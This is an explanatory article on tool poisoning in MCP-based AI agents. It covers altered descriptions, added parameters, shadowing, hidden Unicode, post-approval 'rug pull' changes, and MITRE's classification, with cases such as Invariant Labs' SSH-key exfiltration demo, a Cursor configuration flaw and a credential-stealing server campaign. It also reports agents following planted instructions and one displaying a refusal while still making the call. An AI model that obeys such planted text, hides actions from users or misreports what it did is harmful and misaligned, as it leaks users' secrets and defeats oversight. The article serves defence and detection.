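# Tool poisoning as a way to persist in AI agents: how trusted tools are altered, and how to detect, contain and remove the change

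## What makes up an agent's tool, and what it means to poison one

Tool poisoning is an attack in which someone alters a tool that an AI agent trusts, so that ordinary use of the tool serves the attacker. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets the model call tools and act on the results. A tool is a function the model can call, for instance to send an email or read a file. It consists of a definition, which the model reads, and code, which runs when the model calls the tool. An attacker who controls the tool can change either part or make the code return text that misleads the model. The change then works for as long as the tool stays connected. Security specialists call this persistence, meaning that the attacker's influence outlasts the session or event that created it.

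Agents commonly find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The project counted close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits when it announced the current version on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This section describes the mechanics of that version, which may change in the next. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* gives 30 March 2027 as the next version's target date (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026).

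### One tool call from start to finish

In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the component inside the agent's application that lists and calls those tools. The application creates one client for each server, according to the architecture overview of the Model Context Protocol (2026). Some servers run on the user's own machine, typically from an installed package. Others run remotely on the operator's machines, where the user cannot see the code.

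A fictional wholesaler uses an agent to handle its correspondence. The agent has one tool that looks up customers, one that reads files, and one named send_invoice. Before it is poisoned, send_invoice has a one-sentence description (it emails an existing invoice to a customer as a PDF) and two parameters, the invoice number and the recipient's address. Its code fetches the PDF from the accounts system, emails it to that address only, and returns a line confirming that the message was sent. An employee asks the agent to send invoice 1042 to a bakery.

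The model can only use tools that the client has listed. The client gets this list by sending each server a tools/list request, and the server returns a definition of every tool it offers. In the Model Context Protocol specification, a definition consists of a name, a description and an input schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the tool's parameters, their types and which are required. It may also include a display title, an output schema and annotations, which are hints about the tool's behaviour. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. No step in this exchange compares the description with the code, and whoever controls the server controls both.

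The application merges the definitions from all its servers into one collection and makes them available to the model. They become part of the context, which is all the text the model has when it decides what to do. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists what the context holds at the start of each round of work: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the descriptions and schemas of the available tools, and the history of earlier calls and results. Some applications with many servers load definitions only when needed. If an application loads them all at the start, the description of send_invoice is in the context even while the agent is reading a file or looking up a customer.

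The model then chooses a tool and fills in the parameters. For the bakery, it first calls the customer lookup, which returns an email address, and then calls send_invoice with 1042 and that address. The model has little information about how to call a tool besides its definition. If the schema had listed a third required parameter, the model would probably have tried to fill that in too, using whatever its context offered. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that the application show the inputs before sending them, but it requires neither, so an application can leave them out.

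Next, the application routes the call to the right server, which runs the code with whatever access it has, in this case to the accounts system and the company's mail account. The model plays no part in this step and receives no record of it.

A tool can return text, images, audio, links or structured data, as well as error messages so that the model can correct a faulty call. Zhou and colleagues write the context update as Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ∪ {(aₜ, oₜ)}, where Cₜ is the context at round t, aₜ the call and oₜ the tool's output. The context now contains the confirmation from send_invoice, the employee's request and the text of every loaded definition, and the model bases its next decision on all of it. Language models are poor at separating trusted instructions from other content, so they can treat a sentence in a definition or a result as an order.

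Someone who takes over send_invoice could make any of these changes:

- an added parameter: the schema asks for information that mailing an invoice does not require;
- an altered description: new text directs the model to do something beyond sending the invoice;
- hidden logic: the code mails the invoice as before and also does something the definition leaves out;
- a redirected output: what the tool produces goes to a destination the employee did not choose.

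### How MITRE defines the technique

The reference definition of tool poisoning comes from *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American non-profit MITRE. The catalogue groups techniques under tactics, which are an attacker's intermediate goals, such as initial access or exfiltration (getting data out). It lists AI Agent Tool Poisoning as technique AML.T0110 under persistence, the tactic of keeping access across restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions.

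Two definitions of tool poisoning are in use. The older one, in the *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* entry of D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, covers the compromise of benign tools already integrated into the agent's environment, by modifying parameters or descriptions, injecting hidden logic or redirecting outputs. The four changes to send_invoice follow that wording. On 31 July 2026, MITRE broadened the definition to cover any tool that appears benign while its definition, implementation or responses make the agent's behaviour, or the tool's effects, "differ materially from the represented function". The tool may be a built-in integration, a local package, a remote service or an agent skill (a package of instructions and scripts for a particular task), and it may be poisoned from first publication.

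This test looks for a mismatch between a tool's description and its behavior. If the description of send_invoice stated that the vendor keeps a copy of every invoice, the wholesaler might have a privacy problem, but not a poisoned tool. Much then depends on "materially", which leaves room for argument over vague or partial disclosures.

The July revision also divided the technique into three sub-techniques and rated the evidence for each. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025) page. "Realized" means observers have seen it in real attacks, according to insidejob's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, an unofficial copy of the entry. "Demonstrated" is the rating between the two.

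MITRE rates the sub-technique Definition and Instructions (AML.T0110.000) as Demonstrated. It covers all the static text that explains a tool to the model, including parameter names, help text, examples and the instruction files of skills. An application may show the user less of this text than it gives the model, so a human reviewer can approve a definition without seeing the harmful part. The sub-technique also includes shadowing, where one tool's definition contains instructions about another tool. For example, a poisoned calendar tool could change how the agent fills in the recipient of send_invoice, even if send_invoice is unchanged and the agent never calls the calendar tool.

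MITRE gives Implementation (AML.T0110.001) its highest rating, Realized. The harm comes from the tool's code and doesn't depend on the model reading or following malicious instructions. MITRE describes an email tool, similar to the running example, that sends the requested message but silently adds a blind-copy recipient. The entry cites postmark-mcp, an email package with a backdoor that stole users' messages.

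Runtime Response (AML.T0110.002), which MITRE rates Feasible, covers a malicious or compromised tool that returns content meant to steer the agent's next steps. That content may be an instruction, false data or an invented error message, and the tool can mix it with genuine results. Redirected output has no category of its own in this scheme. It belongs under Implementation if altered code changes the destination, and under Runtime Response if the tool's answer gets the agent to send the data elsewhere.

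The technique as a whole is rated Realized, and Implementation is the only sub-technique with the same rating. By contrast, most of the attacks that Zhou and colleagues review work through descriptions and other metadata. A defender who read only that research might spend most of their effort on wording and too little on code. The ratings record how strong the known evidence is, not how often attacks happen or how much damage they do. A poisoned response that nobody noticed would therefore leave its sub-technique at Feasible.

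### Why the influence lasts

Ending a conversation does not end a poisoned tool's influence, because the altered text or code is stored outside the conversation. MCP itself no longer has a session to end, since the July 2026 version dropped the opening handshake and the session identifier, and each request now stands alone. Whether the influence continues depends on where the change is stored and whether the agent's application will use that location again.

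The table covers three such places. They are a remote server, which holds both the definition and the code on someone else's machine; an installed package, which holds them on the user's disk; and the client configuration, which lists the servers the application connects to or starts. An attacker who edits the configuration can replace the address of the real invoice server with that of an imitation. "Registry" here means the public directory or package store where users find tools. The entry on installed copies after removal is based on MITRE's description of implementation poisoning, and the others follow from how MCP clients and servers work.

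| Where the change sits | New session | Restart of the application | Change of model | Removal from the registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote server | Survives; the client fetches the same altered tool | Survives; the application reconnects to the same address | Altered code survives; altered text also survives, but the new model may not obey it | Survives while the server runs and the client keeps its address |
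| Installed package | Survives; the files stay on disk | Survives, unless the start command fetches another version | As for a remote server | Survives; installed copies keep running |
| Client configuration | Survives; the altered entry stays in the settings | Survives; the application reads the same settings again | The entry survives; its effect depends on the tool behind it | Survives, unless the entry has to download the removed package again |

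Removing a tool from the registry does the least of the four. It stops new victims from finding the tool but doesn't help existing ones, so a wholesaler who reads that a store has taken down the invoice tool it uses still has to clean up its own machines.

The column for a change of model is easy to misread, because a poisoned description can remain in place after the odd behaviour stops. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) found such wide differences in how often models follow poisoned definitions that it recommends treating the choice of model as a security decision. A firm that switches models might therefore think the problem has gone when the new model is still receiving the altered description with every tool list. A later model might follow it. Hidden code runs whichever model calls the tool, so an email tool altered to send blind copies would keep sending them.

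A remote server's tool list comes with a lifetime in milliseconds during which the client may reuse its cached copy. The official example uses five minutes. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) treats this lifetime as a hint, since the server may change its tools before the time runs out. The server can announce such a change, but only to clients that have subscribed, and delivery is not guaranteed. A client may therefore keep using a clean definition for some minutes after the server has switched to a poisoned one, though its calls still run whatever code is on the server at that moment.

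The reverse delay matters more to a defender, because a client that cannot fetch a fresh list, for instance when the server is down, is allowed to use the expired copy. A poisoned description could therefore stay in an agent's context after the operator has taken the server offline, and could still do harm if it concerns other tools, as in shadowing. A shared gateway can also store lists that a server marks "public" and give the same copy to any user. The Python software kit has safer defaults, with a cache lifetime of zero and no sharing between users, as Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* page notes.

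Zhou and colleagues use "persistence" in a narrower sense, to mean that a poisoned definition keeps influencing the agent throughout a single long task. An attack is ε-persistent if the agent picks the malicious tool with probability at least ε at every round where the attack's triggering condition holds. To test this, they gave agents a 20-round task and a definition that directed them to the malicious tool whenever a certain pattern appeared. They placed the pattern at each round from the second to the twentieth, with 20 runs for each position. The smaller of two Qwen-2.5 models failed to follow the instruction from the start. The larger one sometimes followed it when the pattern appeared in early rounds, but almost never when it appeared later.

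So a plainly worded poisoned definition can have less effect as the context fills up. This is little reassurance, because Qwen-2.5 dates from 2024, the same paper goes on to build an attack that keeps working across rounds, and each new task starts with a short context that includes the poisoned definition. The result also doesn't apply to altered code.

### Attacks that resemble it

Prompt injection means planting text that a model then follows as an instruction. A one-off injection, such as a line in an email that the agent summarises, normally stops affecting the agent when that conversation ends, and MITRE classes prompt injection as execution, not persistence. An agent receives an altered tool definition again with every tool list. Tool poisoning and prompt injection still overlap. Zhou and colleagues class tool poisoning as a type of indirect prompt injection, which arrives through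 material the agent encounters rather than the user's own message. That classification fits poisoned definitions and responses that carry instructions, but not poisoned code, which can work without influencing the model.

Suppose instead that every tool is clean, but a customer hides instructions in a document that the file reader opens. The file reader correctly returns the file's contents. MITRE excludes this case from tool poisoning and covers it in a separate entry, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, which describes content that an attacker places where an agent's tool will retrieve it. The influence can last, since the document affects the agent each time a query retrieves it. Replacing the file reader would not help, because the new one would return the same document.

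Attackers can also poison an agent's memory. MITRE's entry *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers instructions or preferences that an attacker gets into an agent's stored memory, or into the thread of earlier messages that the model rereads. If the wholesaler's agent has stored a preference for copying invoices to an outside address, it may act on that preference even when the send_invoice tool is unaltered. Altered configuration is a separate method, in which the attacker changes the agent's own settings, for example to switch off the confirmation that a user would otherwise have to give. MITRE's entry *AI Agent*, which concerns attackers who use a victim's agent as a remote control, includes both altered configuration and poisoned context as ways to keep control of the agent.

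MITRE places poisoned tools, documents, memory and configuration all under persistence. Since all four can last, they are distinguished by where the change is made, which also determines what a defender has to clean. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, separates insertion, activation and persistence as stages of an attack. For example, a changed parameter in send_invoice may go unused for weeks after its insertion and activate only when someone next needs to mail an invoice.

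A tool that was already malicious when installed is a harder case. The older ATLAS wording excluded it by referring to benign tools already in place, but the July revision includes it. Two other MITRE entries describe how such a tool gets in. *AI Agent Tool* treats agent tools as a route into a victim's supply chain, and *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* covers what happens when a victim invokes one. The distinction still matters to defenders because when an attacker alters a tool after its approval (a "rug pull"), a clean earlier version exists, and a fingerprint of that version (a cryptographic hash of the definition or package) can expose a change in what it covers. A tool that was malicious from the start has no clean version, and its fingerprint will match at every check.

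Skills are even harder to fit into these categories. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) notes that they add executable bundles and make lasting changes to an agent's behaviour when installed. One malicious skill may therefore combine altered instructions, altered code and something close to altered configuration. The threat model for the agent project OpenClaw has separate entries for malicious skill installation, poisoned skill updates and configuration tampering. MITRE also limits what counts as tool poisoning. If a tool package only delivers ordinary malware and does not subvert the tool's stated function, "malicious package" may be the better name.

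In practice, the hardest distinction to draw is between a poisoned response and a hostile document retrieved by an unaltered tool. Both put the same kind of text into the context through the same channel, and the conversation records may look identical. Only comparing the response with the original document shows whether the tool added the text or passed it on. Published work does not always separate the two. Zhou and colleagues count malicious instructions in external resources as tool poisoning, but MITRE's definition would exclude them. Two studies that report success rates for "tool poisoning" may therefore have tested different attacks.

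## Reviewing descriptions and parameters as the model reads them

A defender can find two of the four changes to send_invoice, the altered description and the added parameter, by reading the tool's definition. Both are definition poisoning, in which an attacker rewrites a tool's text to make the model misbehave and may leave the code unchanged. This review works only if the reviewer reads the same text as the model, and many applications show users a shorter version.

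### How a definition steers the model

Even legitimate definitions contain instructions, because the model relies mainly on the definition to call a tool. One may require dates in a certain format, another may recommend looking up a customer before mailing anything, and an agent that ignored these instructions would make faulty calls. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *TRUSTDESC* that applications load descriptions into the system prompt, the block of standing instructions, where the model may take them for the developer's own guidance. False instructions arrive in the same field as legitimate ones. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* notes that this field is free text with no length limit and no security label, so MCP does not help distinguish false instructions from legitimate ones.

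Suppose an attacker adds a claim to the description of send_invoice that company policy requires sending a copy of every invoice to an archive address. When the employee asks the model to send invoice 1042 to the bakery, the model calls the tool twice, once with the bakery's address and once with the attacker's. The schema and the code have not changed, and each call looks like an ordinary use of the tool.

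To add a parameter, the attacker gives send_invoice a third required field, with a harmless-sounding name and a note asking for the customer's payment terms and recent correspondence. Because the field is required, the model collects this material with the customer lookup and the file reader and writes it into the field. Parameter values go to the server, so the attacker has the data as soon as the call arrives. The bakery still gets its invoice, and the employee gets the usual confirmation. If an existing field accepts any text, an attacker can also redefine it without changing the number of parameters, for instance by asking for the customer's bank details after the invoice number.

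Shadowing works without any call to the poisoned tool, as with the calendar tool that redirects invoices. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) calls this an indirect effect, in which the model chooses the right tool but fills in the wrong values. An employee who checks which tool ran will find only the trusted one.

Some misleading descriptions contain no instruction and only exaggerate, so that the model chooses the attacker's tool over an honest rival. Ye and colleagues call this "implicit" poisoning. In one real case they give, two servers both look up programming documentation. One server's description praises its results in superlatives and recommends it for any code-related task, and the model may call it even when the user has asked for the other by name. Whether this counts as poisoning depends on how much the description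 overstates what the tool does. Much of the exaggeration is probably just marketing, which makes it hard for a reviewer to object to.

### The first demonstration

The term "Tool Poisoning Attack" comes from the security company Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025). Two of its researchers, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer, built a tool that added two numbers and also took a free-text parameter. In the tool's description, they hid instructions to read private files, copy the contents into that parameter and distract the user by explaining the arithmetic. When they connected the tool to Cursor, a popular coding application, the agent read the user's SSH key (a secret used to log in to other computers) and a configuration file of a kind that often holds credentials for other servers. It then passed both to the tool's malicious server.

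Cursor had asked the user to confirm the call. The dialog showed a short summary of the tool, and even its extended view left out the key.

In a second experiment, the researchers connected a trusted email tool alongside the malicious adding tool. The adding tool's description now claimed that all mail had to go to a different address. The agent sent every message there, even when the user had named a recipient. In the interaction log, the change appeared only in the arguments of the calls.

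These were demonstrations on one application, with no count of failed attempts, and the company recommends its own security product in the same notice. Li and Gao later tested shadowing five times on each combination of four applications and three models, except that Claude Desktop supported only one of the models. The attack succeeded in all but one of the runs on Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. Claude Desktop sometimes refused, and in two cases it displayed a refusal but made the call anyway. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and some newer models follow poisoned text far less often.

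### Seven applications compared

In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked how much depends on the application around the model. They began with a threat model, a systematic list of what could go wrong, which covers 57 threats to five components: the application with its client, the model, the server, the data stores and the authorization server. They sorted the threats with STRIDE, a Microsoft scheme of six categories such as tampering and spoofing, and scored them with DREAD, which adds up five ratings of up to 10 points each. Tool poisoning scored 46.5 out of 50: 10 for damage, 7.5 for reproducibility, 9 for exploitability, 10 for affected users and 10 for discoverability. Only prompt injection in general (50) and command injection (47.5) scored higher. The researchers concede that their scores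 are subjective, and the scores do little more than explain why they chose to test tool poisoning.

The team ran the test in November 2025, connecting seven applications to a malicious server on a local machine and making harmless requests. One poisoned tool had an extra parameter meant to collect private files, much like Invariant's. Another was presented as having priority over all other tools so that it could log their use. The third was meant to make the agent present a link with a concealed destination, and the fourth to make it download and run a script. "Safe" means that the application or its model prevented the attack, "partial" that the attack went ahead with warnings or limits, and "unsafe" that it succeeded undetected.

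| Application | Private files | Logging | Deceptive link | Remote script | Visibility of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Low |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | High |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe | Partial |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe | Partial |
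| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial | Low |

Of the 28 combinations, 16 were safe, seven partial and five unsafe. No application blocked every attack. The study's text gives Claude Desktop an attack success rate of 0%, but its results list it as "partial" for logging.

Many of the safe results had little to do with the application's design. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue withstood the file attack because the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test because, according to the researchers, a text terminal cannot produce such links. Five of the seven applications did not check definitions automatically, and the other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, did so only partially.

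The study design used by Huang and colleagues cannot establish their claim that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. Claude Code did worse than Claude Desktop on the file attack with the same model, which is some evidence that the application matters. But Cursor, which accounts for four of the five failures, ran on a default setting that drew on several models, so it is unclear how much the application itself contributed to its poor results. Both failures on the remote script, by Cursor and Cline, came after an explicit instruction to run it, which is a less serious fault than obeying a description unprompted. Each cell in the results gives one verdict rather than a rate, and the versions tested are now almost a year old.

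### What the approval screen leaves out

A user may approve a tool when connecting it, based on its definition, and again each time the agent wants to call it, based on the arguments. Either screen can hide the information the user needs to check. Li and Gao found that some applications show only a server's name and status, while Cursor, Windsurf and Cline can display full descriptions if the user looks for them. For calls, every application they studied except Cline collapsed the parameters and results by default and displayed a summary written by the model, so an employee whose invoice had gone to the wrong address would read that it had been sent successfully.

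A dialog that includes every parameter value can still leave part of one out of view. In Claude Desktop and Cline, Huang and colleagues had to scroll sideways to read long values, so a stolen password could sit beyond the edge of the dialog. Seeing the full arguments matters most in a shadowing attack, because the false recipient appears in the call to the trusted tool.

Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of the world's scripts, includes some that screens do not draw. An attacker can use these to add text to a tool description that the model receives but the user does not see. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) uses the term "approval-view fidelity gap" for the difference between the description on the approval screen and the one the model receives. How often models act on such hidden text is less clear. In *MCP Tool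 Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, attacks based on Unicode encoding failed in all 209 valid runs. A reviewer should still treat invisible characters in a tool description as a reason to reject it, since an invoice tool has no use for them.

A server can annotate a tool as destructive or non-destructive, but *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) points out that this annotation protects users only if it leads the application to ask for confirmation. If the application relies on the annotation to decide when to ask, an attacker could suppress the prompt by marking a dangerous tool as non-destructive.

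*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, recommends that approval dialogs show the exact call, its parameters and its expected effects in full. It also warns of consent fatigue, where a compromised server asks for approval so often that the user starts approving without reading. Full dialogs make this fatigue worse because they take longer to read. It seems better to do the careful reading once, before the tool goes into use, and to ask for approval at call time only for actions with real consequences.

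### Reading the raw definition

A reviewer at the wholesaler could proceed as follows.

1. Get the raw definition. The server's reply to the tools/list request is the place to start, and the application's settings page is not a substitute. A copy of what the application actually sent to the model is better still. Li and Gao got one by turning on request logging at the model provider.
2. Make hidden characters visible by displaying every non-printing character as its code number, and translate any passage in a language the reviewer does not read.
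3. Read every field. This means the name, title, description and annotations, then each parameter's name, explanation, default, permitted values and examples, and finally the output schema.
4. For each parameter, state which part of the task needs it. If nobody can, reject the tool or ask its developer.
5. Search for anything outside the tool's own job, such as other tools, file locations, web or email addresses, claims to run before everything else, and requests to keep something from the user.
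6. Compare the definitions from all connected servers, looking for duplicate names and for text in one that concerns another.

For the clean send_invoice, the fourth step takes a few seconds because the invoice number selects the document and the address determines where it goes. The request for correspondence fails this step immediately. The redefined invoice number is easier to miss because the field is legitimate and only its description has changed. To guard against this, the wholesaler could enforce its own rule that invoice numbers contain only digits, whatever the server's schema allows.

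Test data gives the fifth step some support. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, the attacks with the highest success rates named a legitimate tool, gave a specific destination for the data and offered a reason, such as compliance. A description with all three features deserves suspicion even if it reads like routine office policy.

Duplicate names are common and not usually malicious. Li and Gao found 379 tools called "add". But when two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor ran the one listed first, even if the model had picked the other. It is safer to refuse the duplicate. Pydantic AI, a framework for building agents, does this when it registers tools, without examining their descriptions. Of the 45 attack scenarios in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, 14 reused a legitimate tool's name, and this check stopped all of them.

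Careless writing is poor evidence of an attack because it is common. Among 52 tools from public servers, Ye and colleagues found seven with no explanation of their parameters and another 19 with only minimal descriptions, so a reviewer who rejected every vague definition would reject half the tools. Once a definition passes, the reviewer should keep the exact text and its fingerprint so that later changes can be detected.

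### What a scanner catches

Reading every description by hand is practical for a firm with 20 tools but not for a store with thousands. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Farooq Shaikh and Biagio Montaruli therefore tested an automatic scanner that examines descriptions when an application registers a tool. It flags any description that matches a pattern typical of instructions, contains encoded data, or runs past 500 characters. They ran it on the 95 descriptions in their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 benign descriptions from ten public servers. They counted a scenario as rejected if the scanner flagged any of its descriptions.

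The scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios (44.4%) and wrongly flagged nine of the 125 benign descriptions (7.2%). The instruction patterns caught all 20 scenarios. The checks for encoding and length caught no others and added three false alarms, so the scanner would have done better on this material without them. Some of the 25 scenarios it missed delivered their harmful text outside the description, for instance in the tool's output. Others put it in the description in a form that the patterns did not cover.

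Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that named a sibling tool for a good reason, such as recommending it in place of the current one. This complicates the advice to look for references to other tools. Shaikh and Montaruli did not test a refinement, but it would be sensible to treat a reference to a tool on another server as more serious than one to a tool on the same server, because a single operator usually controls both tools in the second case.

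The false-alarm rate looks modest until one asks how rare poisoned tools are. Let p be the share of tools that are poisoned, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The chance that a flagged tool really is poisoned is then

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose a store holds 1,000 tools and one is poisoned. The scanner should produce about 72 false alarms (999 × 0.072) and has a 44.4% chance of detecting the poisoned tool, so only about one alarm in 160 is real. A clean result lowers the chance that a tool is poisoned from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,670, which is weak reassurance.

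The figure of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and the share of alarms that are real depends heavily on it. Li and Gao found 14 malicious descriptions among 44,499 tools, most of them apparently proofs of concept. At that rate, about one alarm in 520 would be real. Their search was conservative because it considered only descriptions with one marker of urgency. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Hasan and colleagues that found attack vectors specific to MCP in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers. If 5.5% of tools were poisoned, roughly one alarm in four would be real. But the 5.5% is a share of servers, not tools, and a server with an attack vector may not belong to an attacker.

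The detection rate is no more reliable, because Shaikh and Montaruli took their 45 scenarios from published techniques or devised them, rather than sampling real attacks. An attacker who knows the patterns can also write an attack that avoids them. The paper counts detections by scenario and false alarms by description, so the calculation above is approximate. These limits are no reason for the wholesaler to avoid scanning. Its 20 tools would yield one or two false alarms, and someone ought to read all 20 definitions anyway. In a large store, the alarms would need a second, more careful check before anyone acted on them.

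### Writing the description from the code

Ye and colleagues propose discarding the developer's description and generating a new one from the tool's code. Their system, TRUSTDESC, finds the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, traces all the code that function can reach, and uses a language model to remove the parts the tool never uses. In their example, a tool that searches for academic papers has shared code that can filter by year, but the tool never supplies a year, so a description based on all the code would list a filter that does not work.

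An attacker could also plant persuasive text in the code, so the system first deletes comments, shortens names to 20 characters and removes promotional words. A language model then writes the new description and schema from the remaining code. Finally, the system turns the draft's claims into tasks for an agent to carry out and deletes any claim that fails. For example, one draft claimed that a spreadsheet tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula, and the system deleted the claim because the trial produced an error.

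The researchers tested the system on 52 tools from 12 public servers. An agent completed 175 of 208 tasks (84.1%) with the original descriptions and an average of 182.5 (87.7%) with the generated ones, across the four models that wrote them. Half the tasks came from the generated descriptions, which may have favoured those descriptions, so it is safer to conclude only that replacing the originals does not make tools less useful. With the cheapest commercial model, each description cost $0.013 and took 25.7 seconds to generate.

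The evidence on security is thinner. The team collected seven publicly known poisoned descriptions, five with explicit instructions and two with exaggerated claims. None of the harmful wording survived in the new versions, but the team only compared wording and did not run an agent on the results. Hidden characters should also disappear, provided the application stops loading the original text. An added parameter could survive. If the code of send_invoice accepts a third field, a faithful description will list it and a model may still try to fill it in, so someone still has to ask what the field is for.

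They also simulated an attacker who renames functions and variables to make a tool sound better than an identical rival. Over 15 rounds, the agent chose the altered tool between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time (50% would mean no preference). The rate did not rise from round to round, and the researchers conclude that the system is robust. Some of the spread is probably chance, since the test used only 12 tools. Still, an attacker needs only one set of names that works, and could keep the best of the 15.

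The method's larger limits come from its assumptions. Ye and colleagues assume that the code is not overtly malicious, arguing that attackers rarely hide malware in tools and that existing scanners can find it. This is hard to reconcile with MITRE's ratings, which list stronger evidence of real use for poisoned code than for poisoned definitions. The method also needs the source code, so it cannot check closed or remote tools. If the wholesaler's send_invoice runs on the vendor's machines, the vendor's description is the only one available.

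## Catching changes made after a tool was approved

Even a reviewer who reads every field of send_invoice checks only the definition the server sent that day. The server can send a different one the next time the agent's application requests its tools, and the application may load it without asking for approval again. An attacker can therefore get a harmless tool approved and alter it later. The main defence is to keep a fingerprint of the approved text and check each later definition against it.

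### Why an approval goes stale

Many applications tie an approval to the name of the server or tool, so it covers anything the server later sends under that name. Tying it to the exact text that was approved would be safer, but then every correction to the wording would need a new approval.

According to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency (NSA), a server that users already trust can often change its capabilities or its access to data without anyone's approval. Users often do not know about the change, whether or not it is malicious. The NSA says such changes are easy to overlook because a server can keep making small improvements in the background, and a harmful change looks much like the rest. The agency gives no figures for how common unapproved changes are.

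The documentation for the Model Context Protocol's official TypeScript software kit shows how a running server can replace a tool's description with one line of code. In its example, a reporting tool gets a new description that covers emailing the report as well as running it. Developers have good reasons to change descriptions, such as adding features or fixing unclear wording, so a defender cannot simply forbid changes.

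### What the protocol requires when a tool changes

Under the current Model Context Protocol specification (2026), a server can notify subscribed clients that its tool list has changed, but the notice contains only the name of the event. To find out which tool changed and how, the client has to fetch the list again and compare it with the old one.

These notices are a poor way to detect malicious changes. A malicious server can omit them, and a notice sent while the connection is down is probably lost, because the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed the redelivery of missed messages, according to its change list (2026). Some clients may also ignore notices. A thread on Cursor's user forum, *MCP*, reports that a client did not act on one during a session. Legitimate servers also send many notices, because the TypeScript kit issues one whenever a developer registers, updates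 or disables a tool.

An attacker may even want to send the notice, because it gets the altered text to the model sooner. Under the caching rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a client that receives the notice should discard its cached list immediately rather than wait for it to expire.

Renewed consent gets less attention than notification. The July change list has no item about asking users to approve an altered tool again. In the previous version, published by the Model Context Protocol (2025), a diagram shows an update going from the notice to the new list with no approval in between. The NSA quotes the protocol's own documentation: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". So in practice, whether a changed tool needs a new approval depends on the application. The software developer Simon Willison argued in 2025 that applications should show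 users the initial tool descriptions and alert them if these change.

### A demonstration, a software flaw and a campaign

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates an attack that changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. The researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to their own server, whose only tool supplied a random fact of the day. On its first launch, their server sent a harmless description, which the user approved. On the second launch, it sent a description containing instructions about the WhatsApp tool. The agent then sent the user's message history to the attacker's number through WhatsApp.

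This was shadowing, so the agent never had to call the fact tool. The user had to confirm the WhatsApp message, but would have seen only a bare phone number and what looked like a short greeting unless they scrolled sideways. Some applications at the time showed a tool's description at installation but did not notify users of later changes. The researchers give no success rate. They note that a server built this way could limit its attack to a short period or to certain users, which would make the change hard to trace.

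A flaw in Cursor shows that the same problem affects configuration files. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), of the security company Check Point, describe it in *CVE-2025-54136*. Cursor asked for approval when it first read an entry in a project's MCP configuration, then tied that approval to the entry's name. The entry also contains the command that starts the server on the user's machine. An attacker who could edit the file in a shared code repository could wait for a colleague to approve a harmless command and then replace it. Cursor ran the replacement without a prompt every time the colleague opened the project. The researchers gained remote control of a test machine this way.

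The official record of the flaw, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, covers Cursor 1.2.4 and earlier, with a fix in version 1.3. GitHub, which issued the record, rated the flaw's severity 7.2 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 8.8. GitHub's score is lower because it is based on the attacker needing extensive privileges beforehand, rather than only limited ones. The second assumption seems closer to the situation in a shared repository, where any contributor may be able to edit the file. The US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" for exploitation on 4 August 2025, a day before Check Point published its account, so the entry is weak evidence about what attackers did later.

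Charikov and colleagues tested the fixed version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers an approval prompt. The flaw concerned the command that starts a server, not the text of a tool. A monitor that checked only tool definitions would have missed it, because the replacement command need not offer any tools.

In August 2026, the security company Pillar Security reported an attempt to use delayed changes against real projects. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) reports that one GitHub account submitted 23 pull requests (proposed changes to other people's code) to unrelated AI and software projects in 74 minutes on 10 August. Seventeen would have added a remote MCP server called productivity-suite to a project's configuration, four pointed to a hidden script on the user's machine, and two were directory listings.

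The server offered two plain tools, one to format text and one to summarise it, and counted the calls from each client. After a client's third call, the server changed the tool definitions it returned. The new definitions contained instructions for the agent to look for login keys, cloud credentials and similar secrets, and to hide this from the user. The server also changed its prompts, which are ready-made instructions that an MCP application can fetch by name.

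The evidence for this mechanism is good. Pillar's researchers triggered the change on the live server with harmless requests and found the three-call rule in the server's public source code. There is much less evidence of harm. When Pillar reviewed the pull requests, 19 were closed, four were open and none had been merged, and Fogel does not report any stolen credentials. However, the report appeared two days after the pull requests, which may not have been the only way to reach the server.

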